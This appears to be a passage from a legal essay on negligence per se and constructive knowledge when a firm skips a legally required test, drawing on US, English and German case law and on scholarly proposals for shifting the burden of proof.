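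The best-known decision on the doctrine is the New York Court of Appeals' *Martin v. Herzog* (1920). On an August night in 1915, William Martin and his wife were driving a buggy towards Tarrytown without the lights that the highway law required. Samuel Herzog's car came round a bend and hit them, and Martin died. His widow sued Herzog for straying from his side of the road. Herzog replied that Martin had himself been negligent, which could then defeat the whole claim. The trial judge told the jurors they could give the missing lights as much or as little weight as they liked, and they found Martin blameless.

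Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that this instruction was wrong because the unexcused omission of the lights was "negligence in itself" and jurors had "no dispensing power" to relax a statutory duty. The court gave judgment for Herzog without needing to establish whether Martin knew how hard his buggy was to see.

Cardozo kept negligence separate from causation. Driving without lights neither makes a driver liable nor bars him from recovering damages unless the lack of lights contributed to the accident. But when a car hits an unlit and unseen buggy more than an hour after sundown, a jury can infer the causal connection, and the side that broke the law must then show that other light made lamps unnecessary. Martin's widow pointed to the moon, an electric lamp and the beams of Herzog's own car, but Cardozo doubted that these were enough.

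The inference was easy because everyone knows what a lamp does in the dark. It is harder with a skipped fume test because the jury can't tell from the omission alone what the test would have shown, so the customer will need other evidence of that.

Not every state goes as far as *Martin*, and even *Martin* accepted that in New York the breach of a local ordinance, unlike that of a state statute, was only evidence of negligence. Cardozo noted that this distinction had been criticized, since an ordinance is also law. Ohio refuses to apply negligence per se to administrative rules, and California has a presumption of negligence in its Evidence Code, according to Bexis. Louisiana's highest court has rejected the term "negligence per se". The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, followed it in a case about a commercial vehicle whose driver had not put out the warning devices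 that safety regulations required. The breach did not automatically create civil liability. In such a state, the varnish firm can still argue to the jury that skipping the test was reasonable, though it starts from a weak position.

### The excuses, and the kind of ignorance they cover

Section 15 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* lists five excuses, one of which covers childhood, physical disability and incapacity. The Washington Court of Appeals (1983) quoted an Iowa decision that judges a child's conduct against that of children of similar age, intelligence and experience, even where the same conduct by an adult would be negligence per se. An older list from 1965 was expressly not exhaustive, and the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Restatement 6.04* illustrates its incapacity excuse with a blind man who unknowingly walks through a red light.

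A firm is more likely to argue that it used reasonable care in trying to comply. If the varnish firm sent samples to a competent laboratory and the laboratory tested the wrong tin, the firm may well have that excuse. It also has an excuse if the statute presents its requirements to the public confusingly, or if complying would have created a greater risk of physical harm than not complying.

The remaining excuse, ignorance, protects someone who "neither knows nor should know of the factual circumstances" that make the statute applicable. Those circumstances are the facts that give rise to the duty to test, not the facts the test would have revealed. If a statute requires every varnish maker to test its fumes, a firm that knows it makes varnish has no excuse under this rule, even if it did not know what the fumes do to lungs. The excuse would be available if a supplier had mislabelled the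 ingredients, so that the firm reasonably believed it was selling a water-based paint the statute did not cover.

Under New York City's Local Law 1, a landlord who neither knew nor should have known about a young child was in much the same position as the firm with the mislabelled ingredients. The words "should know" also give constructive knowledge a minor role in negligence per se. A party that should have discovered that the statute applied to it loses the excuse, but the court does not for that reason treat it as knowing what the required test would have shown.

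### Failing to take care and being treated as knowing

Negligence per se establishes that a party failed to take care, while constructive knowledge treats the party as knowing a fact. Courts can find either without the other, so a claimant who needs to prove only a failure of care can leave out the most difficult part of the argument about knowledge. A customer injured after a firm skipped a required test must show that a statute required the test and that the firm did not run it. To prove causation, the customer will usually also have to show that a proper test would have exposed the danger, but does not need a legal rule that treats the firm as knowing that result.

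If a statute had required toxicity tests in 1937, Massengill would have broken the law by selling Elixir Sulfanilamide untested. The families of the people who died from it could then have proved negligence without disputing the company's claim that the deaths were unforeseeable.

However, negligence per se lets the customer prove only negligence. A skipped test or check does not by itself defeat a disclaimer that covers unknown defects, trigger a reporting duty that depends on having information, or prove that an employer who left an I-9 form blank knowingly hired an unauthorized worker. Each of these results requires actual knowledge or a separate rule that attributes knowledge to the party.

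Even constructive knowledge may not be enough for punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, in addition to compensating the victim. Courts usually look for something like malice or conscious disregard of a risk. A rule that treats a careless firm as knowing a fact does not show that anyone at the firm was indifferent to it. The claimant needs evidence of what people at the firm actually thought, such as an e-mail cancelling the test because the result might be bad.

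Congress listed breach and knowledge separately in a federal statute that protects gun makers and sellers from many lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products. The statute's exceptions, as the Pennsylvania courts quote them, include one for negligence per se and another for a maker or seller that "knowingly violated" a law on the sale or marketing of guns. A dealer who carelessly broke such a law might fall under only the negligence per se exception.

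### The breach must matter to the injury

A chiropractor with no licence to practise medicine treated a woman named Brown nine times, and she became paralysed. Treating her without a licence was a crime, and the trial judge told the jury that it was also some evidence of negligence. The jury awarded her $10,000. Lehman's (1926) majority opinion in *Brown v. Shyne* set the award aside and ordered a new trial.

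Lehman accepted that the licensing law was meant to protect the public from unskilled practitioners. But a licence gives nobody additional skill, and Brown would have suffered the same injury if a licensed practitioner had treated her the same way. She could win by proving that the treatment fell below professional standards, and she had evidence of that, but the missing licence did not help to prove it. A breach of a statute is evidence of negligence only if there is a "logical connection" between the breach and the negligence.

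Brown's obvious reply was that the chiropractor could not have hurt her if he had obeyed the law and stayed out of practice. Lehman rejected this argument. The law was aimed at the risk of careless or unskilled treatment, so Brown had to show that such treatment had injured her. If the varnish firm skipped a required test that would have come back clean, it could similarly argue that it broke the law by selling an untested product, but that the customer's injury would have happened anyway.

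Lehman also explained why an earlier manslaughter case was consistent with this. In that case, the prosecution had proved negligence by independent evidence, and the lack of a licence was relevant to whether that negligence was serious enough to be criminal. A breach that does not prove negligence can therefore still affect how serious the negligence appears once other evidence has proved it.

The argument that Lehman rejected was more successful in a case about a skipped check. In 1976, Lloyd Fullman bought a rifle and .22 cartridges from a Sears store in Delaware. His earlier convictions, including one for attempted robbery, barred him from buying them. He showed a driving licence and stated falsely on a federal form that he had never been convicted of a felony. Delaware law also required two local property owners to identify anyone buying a "deadly weapon", a term that included pistol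 cartridges, and these cartridges fitted pistols. Sears did not ask for this identification. Six weeks later, Fullman shot James Hetherton in the head while Hetherton, an off-duty police officer, was working as a restaurant guard.

In *Hetherton v. Sears, Roebuck & Company*, Higginbotham (1979) held that skipping the identification was negligence per se. The Hethertons did not have to show that Sears knew Fullman was a felon, or that the law should treat it as knowing. Sears argued that the check would have made no difference because it would only have confirmed Fullman's true identity. This argument is strong as to what the check would have shown, since the identification would not have revealed his criminal record.

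The court replied that the check was also an obstacle. It was burdensome, perhaps deliberately so, and Fullman had come to the shop without two property owners, so the sale could not have gone ahead then. A jury could, but did not have to, find that the breach caused the shooting. The court relied partly on *Franco v. Bunyard*, an Arkansas case in which a shop sold a gun to an escaped convict who had no identification.

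These decisions can be reconciled. The gun law was meant to keep weapons away from people like Fullman, and he got one, so the injury came from the risk the law addressed. Brown, by contrast, had not yet shown that the chiropractor was unskilled or careless. A statute that forbids the sale of varnish until it passes a fume test is closer to the gun law if the fumes are harmful, and the customer could argue that waiting for the test would have kept the tin off the shelf that week. The firm would answer that if the varnish had passed, the same tin would have been on sale a little later. A court that followed Lehman would probably ask what the test would have found.

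### Astra's unfiled reports

Harrikah Stanton was eight months old in December 1971 when a doctor in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, injected her with Xylocaine, a local anaesthetic, before a bone-marrow test. Her heart and breathing stopped, and she suffered severe, permanent brain damage. The drug's manufacturer, Astra, had received 202 reports of adverse reactions between May 1964 and the end of 1970. FDA regulations required it to report unexpected reactions to the agency within 15 working days, but it had reported none.

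In *Stanton v. Astra Pharmaceutical Products, Inc*, Becker (1983) held for the federal appeals court that the jury could properly find Astra negligent per se under Pennsylvania law. The reporting rule was meant to protect people like Harrikah from unexpected reactions, so it covered both the type of harm and the class of victim.

Astra offered three excuses. It said that it neither knew nor should have known that the rule applied, that its lawyer had advised it not to file because Xylocaine was no longer a "new drug", and that it had kept the reports at its plant, where FDA inspectors could see them. The first excuse had some support, because the FDA had written in 1963 that it did not regard the drug as new. But the agency revoked all such opinions in 1968 and asked Astra for the reports, more than three years before the injection. Becker held that Astra bore the risk of its lawyer's mistake.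 Keeping the reports at the plant was not enough, because the inspectors there were not doctors and the statute required Astra both to file the reports and to make them available.

Causation was much harder, because the reports had to pass through several hands before they could have helped Harrikah. Her lawyers argued that:

- The FDA would have studied the reports and seen that even low doses could stop the heart or breathing.
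- It would have required a warning in the leaflet packed with the drug, and the warning would also have appeared in the standard reference book for doctors.
- The doctors in Harrisburg would have read the warning and either avoided the drug or taken precautions.

Four experts supported parts of this account. One, a former FDA adviser, had found 22 deaths among the medical cases in the reports and four among the dental cases. He or she testified that the missing reports would seriously hamper a regulator. None of the four said outright that FDA action would have saved this child. Becker called the question "extremely close" but let the finding stand because a jury could reach it. The FDA had a legal duty to monitor drugs and doctors had a professional duty to keep up with research, so a jury could reasonably infer that each would have acted on the information.

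The jurors also found the question close. They first answered that the failure to file was not a substantial factor in the injury, but awarded $315,000 anyway. The trial judge sent them back to resolve the contradiction, and they changed their answers. A second jury, asked only about the amount, awarded $1.9 million. The appeals court suspected that the first verdict had been a compromise and ordered a new trial on all issues. *Stanton* is good authority that a failure to report can be negligence per se, but weak evidence that such a claim is easy to win.

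The jury also made a finding closer to the case of a skipped test. It found that Astra had negligently failed to carry out adequate dosage studies and to investigate the reactions properly, but that neither failure was a substantial factor in the injury. The jurors had less evidence to work with from a study that was never run than from the written reports. Constructive knowledge of those reports was unnecessary, since Astra had received them. The federal duty covered data that a company had "received or otherwise obtained", and regulators and doctors were the ones who lacked the information.

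The case also shows that a defendant's motives, which are irrelevant to negligence per se, matter to punitive damages. The jury refused punitive damages, having found neither a bad motive nor reckless indifference to patients, and Becker seriously doubted that the evidence could support them. The lawyer's advice and the inspectors' access to the reports did not excuse the failure to file, but both were admissible on punitive damages because they suggested that Astra was not trying to hide anything. Harrikah's lawyers could use two applications from 1969, in which Astra had also left out the reports, as evidence of a plan to conceal them.

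### Is a duty to produce information a safety standard?

Other courts would have dismissed the negligence per se claim in *Stanton* at the start. Janet Talley, the plaintiff in the decision with the speed-limit example, had a spinal implant that the manufacturer had allegedly marketed for a use the FDA had not approved. The court held that the approval requirement was administrative and did not set a standard of care. *Bish v. Smith & Nephew Richards, Inc* (Crawford, 2000), a Tennessee decision about similar implants, quotes the central passage of that ruling. According to that passage, a requirement to obtain a licence, or "to file a report to support a regulatory scheme", can't support negligence per se, even if the scheme as a whole exists to keep people safe.

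The reasoning has some force. A speed limit governs how drivers treat other people on the road, while a filing rule governs what a company sends to an office. Breaking the filing rule doesn't make the product more dangerous, and the office might have done nothing with the report. The regulator also has its own remedies. The FDA often deals with unreported reactions by warning letter, although civil and criminal penalties are available, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *DOJ Targets Failure to Report Adverse Events* (2026). A federal appeals court used this point against a patient in a Wisconsin case that the Wisconsin Law Journal (2001) describes. The state could suspend the licence of a hospital that didn't keep written policies, which supported the conclusion that the rule requiring them was not a safety statute.

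Bexis (2021) objects that claims over unreported injuries let plaintiffs avoid the usual requirement to prove with expert medical evidence what caused their own injury. Medical device claims face a further obstacle because the US Supreme Court has read the federal device law as leaving enforcement to the federal government. Plaintiffs have tried to get around these problems. Hughes, for example, sued the device maker Boston Scientific in a case that reached the Fifth Circuit, pleading the missing reports as a failure to warn and negligence per se as a separate count.

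Some information duties, however, plainly exist to prevent a particular injury. The Arkansas court in *Franco* said that the identification form for gun buyers was not "a mere matter of record keeping", because the seller had to see identification before handing over the gun. The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site lists a California decision, *Daum v. SpineCare*, that found negligence per se where researchers had not given a patient the information that consent rules required, and a Missouri decision, *Bradley v. Ray*, that rejected the doctrine for a failure to report child abuse. The label "reporting duty" therefore doesn't settle whether negligence per se applies, and neither does the label "safety". Reed Smith's *D. Kansas Holds No Negligence Per Se* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal court in Kansas refused to apply the doctrine to hospital cleanliness regulations in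 a suit that alleged operations with unsterile tools.

Mark Geistfeld offers a better approach in the *Iowa Law Review*. He argues that courts have focused too much on a statute's purpose and should ask whether the statute rests on a policy decision relevant to the tort claim. A legislature that requires a fume test has decided that the danger justifies the cost of looking for it. A jury would have to decide almost exactly the same thing in an ordinary negligence case against the varnish firm. A requirement to send the result to an agency within 15 days is less useful to the jury, because it reflects a decision about how the agency should work.

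On this approach, a duty to test is easier to treat as a safety standard than a duty to file. A careful maker might test its varnish even if no statute required it, but it probably wouldn't send the results to the government. But none of these decisions concerned a maker that broke a specific statutory duty to test its own product, and a court that followed *Talley* could still classify the test as one step in an approval procedure. The customer's case is strongest if the statute forbids the sale of varnish that the maker has not tested for harm to the lungs, and weakest if it only requires the maker to keep a test report on file for inspectors.

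## Proving what the skipped test would have shown

Even if a statute forbids selling untested varnish, an injured customer usually has to prove what the test would have found, whether the claim relies on a deeming rule or on negligence. The firm has deprived the customer of the best evidence by skipping the test.

Customers can sometimes replace the evidence that a skipped test would have produced. Varnish changes little in a sealed tin, so a customer's laboratory can test a tin from the same batch. This is harder if the thing that needed testing has changed. A scan today can't show how large a tumour was three years ago, and a developer may have altered or withdrawn an AI model that it failed to evaluate. Even with varnish, the customer's laboratory may use a better method than the statute required. Its results would then prove that the fumes scar lungs, but not that the required test would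 have detected this.

### Knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal

Comment m to section 2 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) requires makers to test their products reasonably before marketing them. Under the same comment, a seller "is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal".

The highest court of Massachusetts adopted this approach in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1998). Florence Vassallo had received silicone breast implants in 1977. When a surgeon removed them in 1993, one had ruptured, and her chest muscles were permanently scarred. The maker, Heyer-Schulte, had done few animal studies and no clinical ones. A jury found the company negligent.

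In Massachusetts, the new rule was a concession to makers. The state's warranty law had presumed that a maker knew every risk of its product, including risks that nobody could have discovered at the time of sale, so a claimant did not have to show what any test would have revealed. Justice Greaney thought this pointless, because the law aims to induce conduct that people are capable of, and nobody can warn of an undiscoverable risk. The change made no difference to Vassallo, who had already won in negligence. Under *Products Liability Claims* (2025), the state's model jury instructions, a maker still need only warn of a risk that was foreseeable at the time of sale or that reasonable testing would have uncovered. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective.

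Comment m applies even without a statute, but a statutory testing duty would make it easy to show that reasonable testing included the required test. The customer would still have to prove what that test would have revealed.

The evidence against Heyer-Schulte shows how a claimant might prove what a skipped test would have shown. The company had tested the toxicity of the silicone gel it bought from Dow Corning. The gel passed 7-day and 30-day tests but failed a 90-day test because it caused considerably more inflammation and fibrous tissue than the control material. The company kept using the gel, and Greaney found no sign that it had ever repeated the 90-day test. A jury could reasonably infer that more long tests would have produced more bad results. The jurors did not have to rely only on that inference, because the company had also received 129 complaints of ruptured implants in 1976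 alone.

### Why a missing test is not enough

Baxter, which had taken over responsibility for Heyer-Schulte's implants, argued that no evidence showed that further testing would have revealed anything new. The court did not need to decide this, because the other evidence of negligence was sufficient. It agreed with Baxter that inadequate testing is not a separate ground of liability. A claimant can use evidence of inadequate testing to help prove that a product's design, manufacture or warnings were defective.

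The court cited its own earlier decision in a car crash case for the need to show what a test would have revealed. In April 1976, Robert Day and his son took a Chevrolet Corvette for a drive from a dealer's showroom and hit a cable guardrail at 70 to 80 miles an hour. The upper cable rode over the bonnet and cut through the pillars on either side of the windscreen, killing both men. General Motors had never crashed a Corvette into a cable guardrail, but the trial judge would not let the family's lawyers comment on the lack of such a test in their closing argument.

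In *Mason v. General Motors Corp*, O'Connor (1986) upheld the judge's ruling. The family had not shown that a crash test would have produced useful engineering information, that a careful manufacturer could have used that information to prevent these deaths, or that General Motors would have learned anything from the test. If the company already knew that such a crash would sever the pillars, omitting the test was not negligent. The family might then have had a better claim about the pillars themselves, but the missing test would not have strengthened it.

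Defence lawyers use decisions like this to argue more broadly against a separate claim for failure to test. Bexis has collected more than 130 decisions in which courts refused to recognise one. The most widely cited is *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle & Co.* (1989), in which a federal court in Minnesota reasoned that makers test products to find dangers, which they can then remove or warn about. If the design, manufacture and warnings are all sound, the missing test has injured nobody, and if one of them is defective, the claimant can sue over that defect. A separate claim would therefore help only claimants who can't prove that the product was defective.

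Some courts object that claimants are guessing at what the skipped test would have shown. In *Phillippi v. Stryker Corp.* (2010), a case about a pain pump, a federal court in California called the link between a known injury and the unknown outcome of a hypothetical test "entirely speculative". Another worry is that a duty to test would have no limit, since a maker can always run one more test. In *Rodriguez v. Stryker Co.* (2012), a federal appeals court held that Tennessee law does not require companies to look for hidden risks that neither they nor the medical profession had reason to suspect.

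A statutory testing duty largely resolves the worry about limits, because the legislature has decided which tests makers must run, whether or not they suspect anything. It does not resolve the objection about guessing what a skipped test would have shown. In *Jones v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1985), a woman suing over an oral contraceptive relied on federal drug law and negligence per se. The California appeal court refused to presume that the studies she said the company should have done would have established causation.

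Many of these decisions still treat inadequate testing as part of a claim about design or warnings, and one court on Bexis's list said that it might also be relevant to punitive damages. But some of the decisions conflict with comment m. A federal court in Virginia held in 2010 that a maker's duty to warn does not include a duty to conduct studies. In a state that follows this view, a maker is not responsible for what reasonable testing would have revealed unless another rule required the testing.

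The defence seems right that a missing test can't injure anyone if the product is safe. Its complaint about speculation is less convincing when a statute required the test, because the defendant is relying on uncertainty it created by breaking the law. Courts also routinely estimate what would have happened, as the Xylocaine jury did when it considered what regulators would have done with Astra's unfiled reports. The difficulty is how to decide a case when the estimated probability is low.

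### When the test might have missed the danger

Suppose the customer has proved that the varnish fumes scar lungs. The statute required one fume test, which detected this kind of injury 40% of the time in trials on substances already known to be harmful. In a civil case, the customer has to prove facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning they are more likely true than not. The skipped test would probably have missed the danger, so the customer can't prove that the firm would have learned of it by testing. Although the firm broke the law and sold a dangerous varnish, a deeming rule can't treat it as having known of the danger.

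Now suppose the statute required three tests, each with the same 40% chance of detecting the danger. If the tests are independent, so that a miss by one does not make a miss by another more likely, the chance that all three miss is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The chance that at least one detects the danger is

1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%.

The customer therefore succeeds. Two independent tests would have been enough, with a 64% chance of detection.

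This calculation depends heavily on the tests being independent. The scarring might develop so slowly that all three tests end before it appears. If experts put the chance of this at 50%, and agree that each test otherwise has an 80% chance of detecting the scarring, a single test still has a 40% chance overall (half of 80%). But three tests now have a chance of only 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³), or 49.6%, so the customer narrowly loses.

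| Tests required | Chance of detection if the tests are independent | Chance of detection if they share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 49.6% |
| 10 | 99.4% | Just under 50% |

Repeating tests with the same blind spot can never raise the chance of detection above 50% in this example. But a small change in the experts' estimate could reverse the outcome. If they put the chance of a shared blind spot at 40%, and a single test still detected the danger 40% of the time, three tests would detect it about 58% of the time.

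For example, Heyer-Schulte's seven-day and 30-day tests both missed a reaction that appeared at 90 days, and repeating them might have produced only more passes. A claimant with a tin of the varnish may be able to show whether the skipped test would have revealed the damage by finding out how quickly it develops. If the damage appears within hours, there is no need to allow for the chance that the test was too short to detect it. If it takes months, the claimant loses unless the statute also required a longer test.

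A negligence claim can fail even when detection was likely, because the customer must also show that the firm would have acted on the result and prevented the injury. If the test had a 78.4% chance of detection and the firm had a 60% chance of then preventing the injury, the combined probability is about 47%. A deeming rule removes this second step when knowledge alone has a legal consequence, such as the loss of a disclaimer.

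The balance of probabilities also produces all-or-nothing results. With a thousand injured customers, a firm that skipped the 40% test pays none of them, while one that skipped the three independent tests may pay them all. Courts could instead award each customer 40% of the loss in the first case. But Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, points out that similar proposals for toxic chemicals assume there is enough research to calculate the percentage. For most chemicals there isn't, so a firm that has done no research might be the only one sure of escaping liability.

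### Reversing the burden of proof

If a firm shreds a laboratory report, a jury can reasonably infer that the report was bad for the firm, since the firm presumably knew what was in it. A firm that never ran the test did not know the result, so its omission is weaker evidence of what the result would have been. The case for shifting the burden of proof to this firm rests more on fairness than on any such inference, since the firm would otherwise benefit from its own breach.

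German medical law shifts part of the burden of proof from the patient to the doctor. Section 630h(5) of the German Civil Code, which took effect in 2013 and largely codified earlier court decisions, applies when a doctor fails to obtain a finding that good practice required, for example by not ordering a scan. The patient must show that the scan would with "sufficient probability" have produced a result requiring further action, and that ignoring such a result would have been a gross error. The court then presumes that the omission caused the injury unless the doctor proves otherwise.

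The patient therefore still has to prove what the skipped test would have shown, but to a lower standard than usual. German judges ordinarily have to be convinced of a fact, but here they need only find a "sufficient probability", which they generally take to mean more than 50%. The rule then presumes that acting on the result would have prevented the injury. A similar rule for products would help the varnish customer whose chance of success fell from 78.4% to 47% because nobody could be sure how the firm would have reacted. It would not help the customer with a single 40% test, because 40% is below the threshold.

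Under the section, some doctors will pay damages for injuries that no treatment could have prevented. A patient with an aggressive cancer, for example, might have died just as soon even with a prompt scan. Requiring a gross error makes such cases rarer but does not eliminate them. The section also applies only to medical treatment, so it doesn't help someone suing a manufacturer.

A legislature could go further and require the firm to prove that the skipped test would have missed the danger. This would matter mainly when nobody knows the detection rate, because the firm would then lose cases that the customer loses now. If everyone accepts the 40% detection rate, the firm still wins, because it can prove that the test would probably have missed the danger.

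Wagner proposes a broader reversal of the burden of proof, covering whether the product caused the injury as well as what a test would have shown. In cases about toxic products, a claimant would have to prove that the maker had not done minimal safety testing, that the claimant's exposure to the product was normal or foreseeable, and that the exposure might have caused a serious injury of the kind the claimant suffered. The court would then presume that the product caused the injury. The maker could rebut the presumption by showing that the product is harmless, even with tests it ran after the claimant sued.

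Wagner distinguishes two kinds of scientific uncertainty. Scientists can't resolve some questions at any reasonable cost. For example, they would need about three million exposed animals, and three million more for comparison, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Other questions remain open only because nobody has paid for fairly basic tests. Courts make claimants bear both kinds of uncertainty. Wagner would shift the second kind to makers that skip the basic tests, and in practice those makers would have to overcome the first kind as well.

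Some US judges have already done something close to this when a defendant's misconduct was serious. In *Elam v. Alcolac, Inc.* (1988), a Missouri chemical plant had disregarded rules on monitoring and reporting its toxic releases, so its neighbours could not show what they had breathed in or how much. The court ruled for them anyway, reasoning that the company's conduct had made the proof impossible. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, although a county inspector had notified the hotel of its violations three times. Nobody knew how they had drowned, but the California court found for the family.

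Critics accused the *Elam* court of abandoning rational analysis. Their concern is serious because many illnesses have several possible causes, so a presumption may force a company to pay for cancers its product did not cause. Wagner accepts that her rule could be punitive and might bankrupt some firms. She suggests a grace period of five to ten years and perhaps a cap on damages, and argues that firms could avoid the presumption cheaply by testing.

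That low cost creates a different problem, because a maker could return the burden to the claimant by completing minimal testing, even if the results were worrying. For now, minimal testing would probably mean one or two short laboratory studies. Wagner concedes that after such studies the maker would have practically no chance of being held liable in many courts, which demand much more extensive evidence of causation. A maker that completed a full set of tests showing a low risk would receive immunity even if later research proved the product harmful, so victims would bear the losses from any harm the tests missed.

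### Paying for inadequate research, or ordering more

In *Eliminating General Causation*, Margaret Berger (1997) proposed removing the problem of proof more completely, by no longer requiring claimants to prove general causation. General causation means that a product can cause the type of injury at issue, while specific causation means that it caused this claimant's injury. Companies would instead be liable for failing to develop and share the information people need to assess a product's risks.

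Under this proposal, the varnish firm would be liable for exposing customers to a product without finding out what it might do to them, so a court would not have to reconstruct the missing result. The proposal has some appeal where a statute required the research, because the breach is then clear and the company can't claim to be surprised. But the customer's damages still depend on an injury. If the varnish did not scar anyone's lungs, the firm would be paying for an illness it did not cause, while a competitor that had done its research would pay nothing to a customer with the same illness. A fine would punish the firm for skipping the research without creating this disparity.

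A court could instead order the research, as Alexandra Lahav proposes in *The Knowledge Remedy* (2020). She observes that studies of whether a product can cause an injury are too expensive for claimants, and that defendants often benefit from not doing them. Under her proposal, as the legal review site Jotwell describes it, courts in certain toxic injury cases would order the defendant to pay for independent research into whether its substance can cause the claimant's type of injury. According to *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* (2020), a commentary, a court would first have to find misconduct by the defendant.

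The remedy suits a firm that has skipped a statutory test. The breach would readily count as the required misconduct, and the court would be ordering something close to what the legislature had already required. The remedy also replaces a presumption with evidence, so neither side wins merely because nobody ran the test. Independent testing is important because, as Lahav notes, defendants sometimes limit or manipulate their studies to avoid bad findings.

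Wagner's *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2023) builds on Lahav's proposal. She argues that disclosure is not enough when a company has avoided or distorted the relevant research, and that tort law should force large companies to investigate rigorously any harm they may be causing but have deliberately avoided learning about.

However, research can take years. In the 1980s, a US government study of whether a chemical caused cancer in animals took about six to eight years, according to figures in Wagner's earlier article. A sick claimant might die before the result came, and the court would have to keep the case open or let the claimant return later. A deeming rule also depends on what the skipped test would have shown, which the new study might not establish. The study could prove that varnish fumes scar lungs without showing that the test required before launch would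 have revealed it. That would not matter to a claimant who only needs to prove causation.

### A harmless product that nobody tested properly

The proposals differ most when the maker neglected its research but the product turns out to be safe. Berger discusses an example, the litigation over Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. Parents sued its maker, Merrell, claiming that the drug had caused their children's birth defects.

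Merrell's research was poor. Wagner, drawing on work by the law professor Joseph Sanders, reports that the company did only a few safety studies, all after the drug was on the market. In research from 1967 and 1968, animals on higher doses seemed to have more problems, but Merrell's scientists reported no effect and presented no statistical analysis. A grand jury had also indicted the company and three of its scientists over data withheld from the FDA about another drug, MER/29.

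Much better evidence about Bendectin appeared later, and it favoured Merrell. By the time a Bendectin case reached the US Supreme Court in 1993, an expert for the company could cite more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that the drug caused malformations. In 2013 the FDA again approved the same combination of ingredients for nausea in pregnancy.

The poor research nevertheless persuaded some jurors. In 1991, a Texas jury awarded the Havner family $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $15 million. Researchers who surveyed several of the jurors found that the jury had spent more time on Merrell's scientific misconduct than on any other evidence and had confused negligence with causation. The Texas Supreme Court later overturned the award because the evidence of causation was insufficient.

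Under comment m, Merrell's neglect would not have mattered, because proper testing would have revealed no danger that the law could treat Merrell as knowing about. An order for independent research would have cost Merrell money, but the results would have cleared it. Berger's approach could make Merrell liable for its poor research despite the reassuring studies. Under Wagner's presumption, Merrell could avoid liability by proving that the drug was harmless, but the Havner verdict suggests that jurors who disapprove of a company's research may be reluctant to accept such proof.

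The defence lawyers' argument is strongest here. In a case on Bexis's list, a federal court in Illinois wrote that a company that breaches a duty to test is not liable "if the product turned out to be completely safe". That is right for compensation and for any rule that treats the company as knowing of a danger, but a legislature can still fine the company for skipping the test.

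## Why criminal law seldom accepts constructive knowledge

A fine for skipping the test punishes only the breach, so prosecutors may want a heavier charge when customers suffer serious injuries. Suppose a statute makes it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to sell varnish knowing that its fumes damage the lungs. The owner of a varnish firm skipped the required test, which would have revealed the danger if properly done. Those facts could establish knowledge under a civil statute with a deeming rule, but they normally don't under the criminal statute.

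### "Should have known" in a criminal court

In *Roper v Taylor's Central Garages* (1951), the English judge Patrick Devlin distinguished people who deliberately avoid inquiring because they do not want the answer from people who merely neglect an inquiry that a prudent person would make. He called the second case constructive knowledge and said it generally has no place in criminal law.

The usual justification is that a serious conviction condemns a person for a choice. A seller who knows about the fumes has chosen to expose customers to them, while a careless seller has not. The US Supreme Court relied on this idea in *Elonis v. United States* (2015), which concerned a man who had posted violent lyrics about his estranged wife on Facebook. The trial judge had let the jury convict him if a reasonable person would have foreseen that readers would take the posts as threats. Chief Justice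 Roberts wrote that this standard belongs to civil liability and does not fit the usual requirement that a criminal be aware of wrongdoing. The statute in *Elonis* mentioned no mental state, so a defendant has a stronger argument under a statute that contains the word "knowing".

An English appeal tested the principle in a case about a skipped examination that the law required. In February 2012, Honey Rose, an optometrist in Ipswich, saw a seven-year-old boy for a routine eye test. Regulations required her to examine the back of his eyes, but she did not do so properly. Fluid building up in his brain was making his optic nerves swell, and he died five months later. Prosecutors argued that a competent optometrist would have seen the swelling and referred him urgently. A jury convicted Rose of gross negligence manslaughter, which requires a reasonably foreseeable, serious and obvious risk of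 death.

In *R v Rose* (2017), the law required an examination that Rose did not carry out, and the prosecution's case was that it would have shown the swelling. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction. It held that a jury must judge foreseeability by what the defendant knew at the time of the breach, not by what she would have known if she had done her duty. Nothing Rose had actually seen suggested that the boy might die. Sir Brian Leveson warned that the prosecution's approach would make professionals guilty of manslaughter for omitting routine eye or blood tests that would have revealed a fatal condition. The court refused to treat Rose as knowing what the examination would have shown, even though the offence was one of negligence and did not require knowledge.

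In the United States, the Constitution also limits legislatures' use of presumptions. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the judge in a homicide trial had told the jury that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of voluntary acts. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because jurors might have taken this as binding, which would have relieved the prosecution of proving intent beyond a reasonable doubt. An instruction that a maker who skipped a test is presumed to know the result would have the same defect. Jurors may still infer knowledge from the evidence if the inference is rational. The civil rule that permits an inference from a skipped inquiry therefore carries over to criminal trials much better than the rule that deems the party to know the result.

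The missing result is also harder to prove in a criminal case. In a civil court, it was enough for the varnish customer that three independent tests together had a 78.4% chance of detecting the danger. That leaves more than one chance in five that the owner would have learned nothing, which is surely a reasonable doubt.

### How far wilful blindness extends knowledge

Criminal courts make one large exception to the requirement of actual knowledge. The leading American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger in a Tijuana bar, who gave his name only as "Ray", offered Charles Jewell marijuana, then offered him $100 to drive a car across the border. Jewell took the job, and customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the back seat. Jewell admitted noticing the compartment but said he did not know what was in it.

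The trial judge told the jury that it could convict even if Jewell had not known, as long as his ignorance was entirely the result of a "conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction. Judge Browning reasoned that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable, and that in ordinary language people "know" things they are less than certain of.

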